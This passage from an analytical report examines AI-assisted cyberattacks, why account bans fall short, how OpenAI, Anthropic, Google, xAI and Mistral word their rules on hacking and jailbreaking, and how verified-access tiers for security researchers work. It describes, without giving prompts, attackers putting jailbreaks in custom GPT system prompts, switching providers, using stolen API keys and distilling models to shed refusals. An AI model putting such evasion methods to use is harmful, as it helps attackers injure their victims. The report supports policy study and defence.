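None of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new. According to the NCSC, the agents work faster than people without such tools, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. They also create a lot of suspicious activity, which makes them fairly easy to detect, at least for now. The agency said established security practices could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

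The statement supports the view that AI mainly speeds up old methods, but it also shows why that can be serious. An agent may take minutes to find a forgotten password or unprotected system that might once have gone unnoticed for years. One such framework was reportedly involved in an attack on the European Commission in October 2026, so the problem is not limited to small organisations with poor security.

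Three weeks before the statement, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were then discovering far more vulnerabilities than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later statement, because attackers may have been using AI more often to find old, well-known weaknesses while making little use of the newly discovered ones.

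A victim's records may show that requests arrived too quickly for a person to have sent them, or contain traces of a known framework, but they rarely show which model the attacker used or what it refused.

### What account bans achieve

A ban stops an attacker from using that account, and the investigation behind it can protect other people. Anthropic warned the organisations the espionage group had attacked, shared information with authorities and improved its classifiers. The warnings probably did more than the ban to help any victims that hadn't noticed the break-in.

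Banning an attacker's account leaves them with everything the model has already produced. Ransomware keeps working after its author loses access to Claude, and nobody can recall copies the author has sold. Many attackers also keep their records outside the provider's systems. In the espionage campaign, the group's own software tracked the progress of each attack, so someone with a new account could presumably have continued from the same point.

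Attackers can also move to another provider. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called "A2Z", and the following year Anthropic disrupted an operation that OpenAI linked to the same people. OpenAI made the connection after Anthropic published its findings, and neither company would have seen it from its own records alone. Public reporting can therefore help providers recognise people others have already banned.

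Some attackers are ready to switch before they are banned. One Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic investigated automatically began using a victim's AI keys as soon as it obtained them. The same group created verified accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, getting past their identity checks. There is no evidence that it did this at an AI company, but people with those skills would have little trouble replacing a banned account.

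Bans probably work better against attackers with fewer resources. A beginner who loses a paid account may not know how to get another or run an open-weight model. Bans also disrupt hacking GPTs that depend on a single provider. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many banned attackers return, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the period covered by its September 2026 report. It credits the extra safeguards on those models. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers also had less opportunity to misuse these models. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before releasing it to the wider public. Anthropic could also have missed some misuse.

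### Attacks that companies can't see

Companies detect only some misuse and publish only some of what they detect, so their reports tend to overrepresent careless attackers and dramatic cases. The reports therefore can't show how common misuse is or what share of attacks involve AI. None of the companies has published how many attackers its safeguards stopped compared with how many they missed, which would be the most useful figure.

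In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that Anthropic's data probably understate the problem, because the company sees only the use of its own models and capable attackers may prefer open-weight ones. This seems likely for the number of attackers, but it is less clear for the severity of a typical attack, since Anthropic deliberately chose notable cases to publish.

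A Lawfare commentary calls open-weight models extremely useful for coordinating various offensive tasks, and Axios reports that their improvement gives attackers more choices outside monitored services. If attackers switch to these models, AI companies may record less misuse even as attacks increase.

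## Platform rules and verified access for security work

An AI company's usage policy is good evidence of what the company has promised to prohibit, but it doesn't show how often the company enforces the prohibition.

Rules for security work are hard to write because AI companies want to stop attackers without losing penetration testers as customers. OpenAI and Anthropic now handle part of this problem by checking who their security customers are, instead of relying only on rules.

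### How OpenAI's rules have changed

OpenAI once reviewed each application built on its models. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026). From then on it relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

In January 2024, the month the GPT Store opened, OpenAI added rules for particular services, including a set for people who built GPTs. These banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, which is why nearly every romantic GPT failed the audit by Rodriguez and colleagues. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the separate rules with a single policy for all its products. The current policy does not generally ban romantic companions, so many of the GPTs that failed in 2024 might pass today unchanged.

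OpenAI announced a new version of its *Usage policies* on 21 October 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. It keeps the clauses on malicious cyber activity, circumventing safeguards and unsolicited safety testing, which already appear in a copy printed in November 2025. The addition most relevant to hacking GPTs is a rule about services that pass on access to OpenAI's models.

### What OpenAI forbids now

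OpenAI prohibits using its services to break into, damage or destroy someone else's systems or property, including through malicious hacking. The rule covers what people do with a model, and nothing in OpenAI's list of prohibited uses forbids presenting a chatbot as a hacking assistant. A chatbot presented that way could comply if it helps students practise on their own machines. One that writes malware for criminals would break the rule whatever it is called.

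The ban on circumventing safeguards is easier to apply. A builder who puts a jailbreak in a system prompt breaks the rule even if nobody uses the chatbot in an attack. OpenAI can read the system prompt of anything built inside ChatGPT, whereas it usually can't find out whether a user had permission to attack a target.

OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define it. Read literally, the phrase covers anyone who, without an invitation from OpenAI, sends a model harmful requests to see whether it refuses. Rodriguez and colleagues did this in 2024. Ogundoyin and colleagues also used prompts designed to get past refusals, which would now break the rule on safeguards too. The policy elsewhere allows customers to evaluate and benchmark OpenAI's models, so it is unclear which evaluations count as unsolicited testing. One reasonable argument for the rule is that someone collecting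 jailbreaks to sell could call it research. But independent auditors produced most of the public evidence about refusals in the GPT Store, and anyone who repeats their work on plugins may risk losing their account.

The new access rule requires anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly, to get OpenAI's review and approval first. An application doesn't need approval merely because OpenAI's models power some of its features. A company that resells access to many models, like the one that supplied part of Kriminal's service, would seem to need approval. A hacking chatbot with its own name and system prompt is a harder case, because its operator could call it an application.

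For this one type of service, OpenAI has brought back the advance approval requirement it dropped in 2022. Someone selling a chatbot to criminals is unlikely to apply, but the rule lets OpenAI shut down an unapproved reseller without first proving that any of its customers attacked someone.

OpenAI also tightened its rules on using its models' answers to train substitutes for them. It explains that such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a concern with hacking chatbots because a seller could train an open-weight model on a commercial model's security answers and give it some of the commercial model's skill without its refusals.

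### Who answers for what a GPT produces

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the builder is "solely responsible" for a GPT's instructions, actions and settings, and for any output based on them. The clause divides responsibility between OpenAI and the builder, but it doesn't determine what either might owe the victim of an attack, who never agreed to the terms.

Given what the store audits found, a builder may have to answer under this arrangement for output that ChatGPT would have produced anyway. The builder could argue that such output isn't "based on" the GPT's instructions, but the terms don't explain how to tell.

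OpenAI reserves the right to remove any GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. Its terms therefore allow it to remove far more GPTs than the seven that disappeared after Rodriguez and colleagues complained. OpenAI also advises people to use only GPTs that they know and trust, but this is hard when they can't see a GPT's instructions.

### How other companies' rules compare

Anthropic's rules on hacking are the most detailed. In September 2025, it added a section on attacks against computers and networks, citing the risks of agents like Claude Code (*Usage policy update*, 2025). The current *Usage Policy* lists eight kinds of prohibited activity, from exploiting vulnerabilities without permission to creating malware. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates this version to 12 November 2026 on its page *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

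Anthropic states that the section does not prohibit security research, testing or tool development on systems that users own, have permission to test, or can test under a bug bounty programme (in which an organisation invites outsiders to report flaws, often for payment). A penetration tester can therefore check the policy to see whether a job is allowed.

Google's much shorter *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption of other people's services. It also forbids manipulating a model to get around its safety filters. Google says it may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but the policy doesn't mention authorised testing, so a tester would have to guess whether Google would make an exception.

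xAI's rules for Grok now appear in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect on 14 August. They prohibit "hacking" in a single word, without mentioning the owner's permission, and allow people to circumvent safeguards only as part of an official red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) or with the company's written consent. They also forbid websites that charge for output that breaks the rules. That is a close description of Kriminal, which ThreatDown exposed five days after this version took effect.

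Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibited illegal activity and phishing but had no clause about malware. By September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, the company had added a clause that forbids customers to create malware or exploit vulnerabilities. ConductAtlas also quotes a ban on circumventing safety filters. The 2025 policy didn't apply to Mistral's open models or to products running on a customer's own infrastructure. If the WormGPT seller called xzin0vich was running a downloaded copy of Mixtral, he wasn't breaking that policy, whatever his customers did.

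| Company | What the rules forbid | Authorised security testing | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breaching another's system; malicious or abusive cyber activity | No general exemption in the usage policy | Forbidden |
| Anthropic | Eight listed activities, including unauthorised access and malware | Expressly allowed | Forbidden without Anthropic's authorisation |
| Google | Facilitating phishing, malware or disruption of services | Possible exception for science, education or public benefit | Forbidden |
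| xAI | Hacking and phishing | Not mentioned | Forbidden except for official red teams or with written consent |
| Mistral | Compromising others' security, including with malware | Not mentioned in the clause | Forbidden |

The differences in wording probably matter more to honest customers than to criminals. All five companies prohibit what the sellers of hacking chatbots advertise, but sellers have used models from at least four of them.

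### When supplying a hacking tool is a crime

An AI company can close a seller's account or sue, but only a state can impose a criminal sentence. Countries that join the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, agree under Article 6 to criminalise the sale or distribution of programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences, if the supplier intends someone to use them for such an offence. The article exempts authorised testing. Countries can opt out of most of the article, but not the ban on selling passwords and access codes, which would presumably cover stolen API keys. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in one respect, because a supplier commits an offence even by merely believing that someone is likely to use a program or data for hacking. An advertisement promising ransomware would be strong evidence of intent or belief, while someone who sets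 up the same base model for a firm of penetration testers should face little legal risk. It is unclear whether any country has prosecuted someone for selling a hacking GPT, since Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 was a civil lawsuit about images.

### The end of custom GPTs

OpenAI plans to retire most custom GPTs on 11 December 2026. By 18 August, people with personal accounts, including paying customers, could no longer create or publish new ones, according to the restriction a user quoted on OpenAI's forum in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). On 26 October, OpenAI stopped affected organisations on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan from creating new GPTs.

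The exceptions are for organisations. Workspaces set up under FedRAMP, the American government's security programme for cloud services, could keep creating GPTs after October. They and organisations with an approved deferral can use their existing GPTs until February 2027. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a GPT's cutoff date depends on where it was created, not on the user's plan. A public GPT made in a workspace with a later date might therefore stay available longer than others.

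OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps. *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that builders can convert an existing GPT into a plugin and keep its instructions, files and apps. Custom actions, the choice of model and the sharing settings don't transfer. Each converted plugin starts as private, so people who used the GPT don't automatically get access.

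The retirement will therefore cut hacking GPTs off from public users more thoroughly than it will eliminate the GPTs themselves. Someone who relied on a jailbreak in the system prompt can carry the text over, although it may no longer work on a newer model. A GPT that depended on an outside program will need rebuilding. The GPTs that Shen and colleagues found in 2024 will not reappear in public unless their builders publish them again, which gives OpenAI another opportunity to check them.

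### What review plugins receive

OpenAI's terms allow it to check plugins but don't require it to. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) cover apps that connect ChatGPT to an outside service, and a plugin can include these apps. OpenAI may review or test an app at any time and may reject or remove it for any reason, but it doesn't have to monitor it. Developers must declare that their apps comply with the rules, may not hide what an app does when they submit it, and can appeal if OpenAI removes it. The service terms of November 2026 also allow but don't require OpenAI to review apps.

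OpenAI screens at least some plugins, since it asks builders to verify their identity and has rejected some submissions. It is unknown how much misuse this screening would catch. The developer terms concern apps that exchange data with other services, but most of the misused GPTs that Shen and colleagues could test conversed with users without using tools. A plugin consisting only of instructions and files might therefore fall outside those terms and be governed mainly by the usage policy.

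### How someone gets verified access

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's counterpart had a single tier until October 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

Applicants must first apply as either individuals or organisations. Individuals can get only the lowest tier of each programme. OpenAI has made a few exceptions, but it doesn't take applications for them. An organisation applies once, through an administrator, instead of having each employee apply.

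The company then checks who the applicant is. Anthropic requires individuals to show a physical government ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI has a similar identity check for individuals, who must be at least 18. The programme isn't available in every region.

Both companies also set conditions on account security. OpenAI requires individuals who join Daybreak to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device needed to log in. It doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager, because it says the passkey must be impossible to copy. Anthropic requires applicants for Defense Access to confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer accept long-lived keys in that tier.

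Applicants also describe their work. For Defense Access and for Blue, a description may be all the evidence they need to give about it. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants proof:

- A penetration testing company can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability.
- A smaller company without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year.
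- A company's own testing team has to document its security programme and its testers' experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

The last condition comes closest to checking whether the team has permission, which a model can't determine from a request. But the team confirms this when it applies, before most of its tests, so Anthropic still trusts the team to ask permission each time.

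Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions have been taking longer because of demand. Once approved, an organisation still has to turn on access for specific people or projects. OpenAI's verified access is off by default, and users must usually enable it for each request.

### What verified access unlocks

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
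|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, and checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
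| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic restricts the tasks individuals can do, while OpenAI also restricts the models they can use. All of Anthropic's tiers include its Mythos models, so an independent researcher with Defense Access can use one of the company's strongest models, but only for defensive tasks. A researcher with OpenAI's Blue access who chooses GPT-6 Astra normally gets its standard safeguards, under which it rarely completes requests for proof-of-concept exploits. To get fewer refusals, the researcher has to use a less capable model.

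OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrates its access tiers at the time with requests about one publicly known flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit and offered other help, such as a way to check for vulnerable versions. With verified access, the same model wrote the exploit but declined to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised testers, agreed to do that. OpenAI chose these examples itself, so they are better evidence of how it wants the tiers to work than of how consistently they do.

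OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, not to be significantly better at hacking. Verified access at that stage therefore let testers use more of the ability GPT-5.5 already had, which is also what sellers of jailbroken wrappers promise.

### What the companies still block and monitor

Approved users still face restrictions. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would still block verified defenders from stealing passwords and deploying malware, among other things. For current Daybreak users, the model may refuse a request or OpenAI's systems may separately block it, and an ambiguous request can trigger either. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. It also acknowledges that its classifiers will sometimes block work that a tier allows.

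Anthropic requires most members to let it store their data so it can look for misuse. By default, people review what its automated systems flag. Organisations that already had an exemption from data storage for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for their internal security work. OpenAI doesn't exempt Daybreak members from data storage by default either. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Red, and OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from network addresses on an approved list.

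Neither company lets members freely turn their access into a product. OpenAI bans members of both tiers from reselling their access or building it into a service for outside customers. Anthropic lets a security firm apply to use Claude on a client's systems if the firm's own staff run the model and the client sees only the finished work. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers, but not yet for products in which customers write their own prompts, such as hacking GPTs.

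Anthropic lets people with verified status in the two lower tiers link that status to some third-party platforms that run on Claude. A company could also, in principle, use this to offer a security chatbot that refuses less often only for users Anthropic itself has checked.

### The case for checking people

Verified access lets a company keep strict safeguards for strangers and relax them for people it has some reason to trust. OpenAI says the principle requires stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive capabilities.

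Verified users also have more to lose from misuse. An anonymous attacker whose account is banned can open another, but a penetration testing firm that misused its access would lose a tool its competitors still had, and the provider would know its legal name. Criminals can forge documents or set up front companies to get Red Team Access, but that would take much more work than writing a system prompt that claims permission.

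Verified access may also reduce demand for hacking GPTs among legitimate users. Some penetration testers presumably try jailbroken chatbots because ordinary ones refuse their requests. If they can get the same help from the provider, they no longer have to send a client's confidential details through a criminal's server.

These arguments are plausible, but there is little evidence about results. Verification settings greatly reduced refusals in OpenAI's tests. Neither company appears to have published how many verified members misuse their access.

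### Who gets left out

Independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies later fix, often through bug bounty programmes. They can join both verified access programmes, but not the tiers meant for penetration testing and exploit development, however experienced they are. Anthropic's Defense Access covers checking whether a vulnerability is real, so the restriction may not affect much routine bug hunting. It would matter more to someone who needs a complete exploit to convince a sceptical software company.

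Newcomers find it even harder to get access. A testing firm founded six months ago can't meet Anthropic's requirement for small firms unless it already has a recognised credential. People under 18 can't join Daybreak, although students practising on their own machines are among the most obvious legitimate users of a hacking chatbot.

OpenAI won't explain a failed identity check, and its support staff can't overturn one, though a person whose documents were misread may be able to try again. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and encourages them to submit better evidence.

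Some people will also object to the identity checks. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that, depending on the method, Anthropic may store a scan of a person's ID, a photo or video, and facial measurements. Security researchers tend to know the harm that a leak of such data can cause. Those who work under a pseudonym, for example to investigate criminal groups, have another reason to refuse.

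Researchers who can't get verified access, or don't want to apply for it, can still run an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's staff did when commercial models refused to help. They lose some capability but don't need anyone's approval, and attackers can run these models too.

### Stolen access and mistaken approval

Buyers already pay for stolen Claude sessions, and a verified account would be worth more to them. The account-security requirements address this risk. ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks. A rule that keys expire after seven days would have cut that short, unless they could also steal the replacement keys.

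A physical security key stops a thief from logging in with only a stolen password, but it may not help if malware on the user's computer takes over a session after login. For this reason or similar ones, Anthropic's higher tiers have further requirements, such as company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Individuals in the lowest tiers don't have to meet these requirements, but a thief who took over one of their accounts would also gain less.

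These protections rely partly on trust, because Anthropic asks the organisation to confirm that it meets several of the security requirements. A careless firm could confirm this in good faith and still have a badly protected laptop.

Errors by the provider can also make approval unreliable as proof that a person passed the intended checks. OpenAI withdrew Blue access from some individuals after it found and corrected a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI doesn't explain what the problem was or how many people it affected.

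### Companies deciding who counts as a defender

OpenAI and Anthropic decide who qualifies for verified access, and they consider more than identity. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours large, well-known organisations. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains why Anthropic might turn an organisation down. Anthropic considers the legal environment in the organisation's country, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since they might pass the capability on. These concerns are sensible, but they mean Anthropic may refuse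 a competent, honest security firm because of where it operates or who its clients are.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in collaboration with the US government. A team testing a power grid outside the United States could therefore depend on a foreign government's view of its application. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including outside the United States.

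Running such a programme probably requires judgements of this kind. The companies could leave more of them to outsiders, as Anthropic already does to some extent by accepting professional accreditations as evidence. But the accrediting bodies assess whether testers are competent and follow professional standards, not how much risk an AI company should take with its most capable models. Neither programme's rules let a rejected applicant appeal to anyone outside the company.
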